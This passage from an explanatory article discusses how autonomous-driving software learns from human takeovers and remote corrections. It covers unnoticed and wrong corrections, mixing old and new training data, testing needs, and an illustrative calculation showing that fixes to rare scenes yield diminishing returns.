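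Mistakes that the human doesn't notice never enter the training data as corrections. The software may even learn them as good driving, because proxy value propagation treats actions as acceptable unless the human corrects them. This training should therefore work much better for overturned trucks in daylight than for dark objects in fog.

The experiments also had unusually attentive supervisors. Sessions in the proxy value study lasted at most an hour, followed by at least three hours' rest, and the researchers assumed that people paid attention throughout. *UniIntervene++* has a second program decide when to intervene and keeps the human as a last resort. This reduces the human's work, but the second program has its own blind spots.

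### Wrong corrections and new faults

A takeover doesn't show what would have happened without it. The car might have braked on its own half a second later, but developers can only estimate this by replaying the scene. When Ren and colleagues shift a correction earlier, the other road users still move as recorded, although a real cyclist might have reacted to the earlier swerve.

Some corrections are wrong, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that poor human driving damages learning. A wrong answer from a remote agent affects one car for a few seconds, but if it becomes training data, it can affect the entire fleet. If a company trains on 10,000 answers and 1 per cent are wrong, the training data will contain 100 bad examples, and they may be concentrated in the confusing scenes where the company has little other data. A second opinion on answers that tell a car to go would help here too.

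Training on rare scenes can also make the software worse at common ones, as the pedestrian scores on ordinary scenes suggest. Developers reduce this risk by mixing old and new data. Gao and colleagues draw about 20 per cent of their training examples from takeovers and the rest from the original data. Proxy value propagation takes half of each batch from human interventions, because examples of uneventful driving would otherwise increasingly outnumber them. Without this balance, the success rate in one simulator fell from 73 to 33 per cent.

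Every update therefore needs new tests, both on the scene it should fix and on everything the old version could do. To be 95 per cent confident that the software now fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 overturned-truck scenes, developers would need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. They will probably have only a handful of real recordings, so nearly all the tests would have to be simulations. Waymo says it validates its software in every release cycle, yet its cars kept passing stopped school buses after a fix.

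### Can the software outgrow its backup?

If each correction removes one kind of mistake, the software might eventually need no human. The fall in requests per mile gives this idea some support. Large fleets also encounter rare scenes often. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles (6.4 million km) a week, so a kind of scene that occurs once in 10 million km should turn up about every 11 days.

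But many kinds of scene may be rarer still. Suppose 1,000 kinds each occur once every 10 million km, and another 10,000 kinds each occur once every billion km. Suppose also, very generously, that developers permanently fix how the system handles each kind after seeing it once.

| Distance driven by the fleet | Encounters with kinds not yet fixed, per million km |
|---|---|
| None | 110 |
| 100 million km | 9 |
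| 200 million km | 8 |
| 1 billion km | 4 |

At Waymo's pace, the first 100 million km would take about four months and remove more than 90 per cent of these encounters. The fleet would still meet nearly 60 such scenes a week, and the next 100 million km would remove only about a tenth of those. The numbers are invented, and a car would handle many of these scenes correctly anyway, but any long list of very rare scenes produces the same slowdown. Roads also change, so new kinds of rare scene keep appearing.

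Real progress would be slower, because developers have to find out about a mistake before they can fix it. If only one in ten encounters with a scene produced a usable correction, the 11 days would become almost four months. Taking the safety driver out of the car makes this worse, because remote staff see only the situations in which the car requests help. To find other mistakes, the company depends on passengers' complaints, automatic searches of its recordings for events like hard braking, and crashes.
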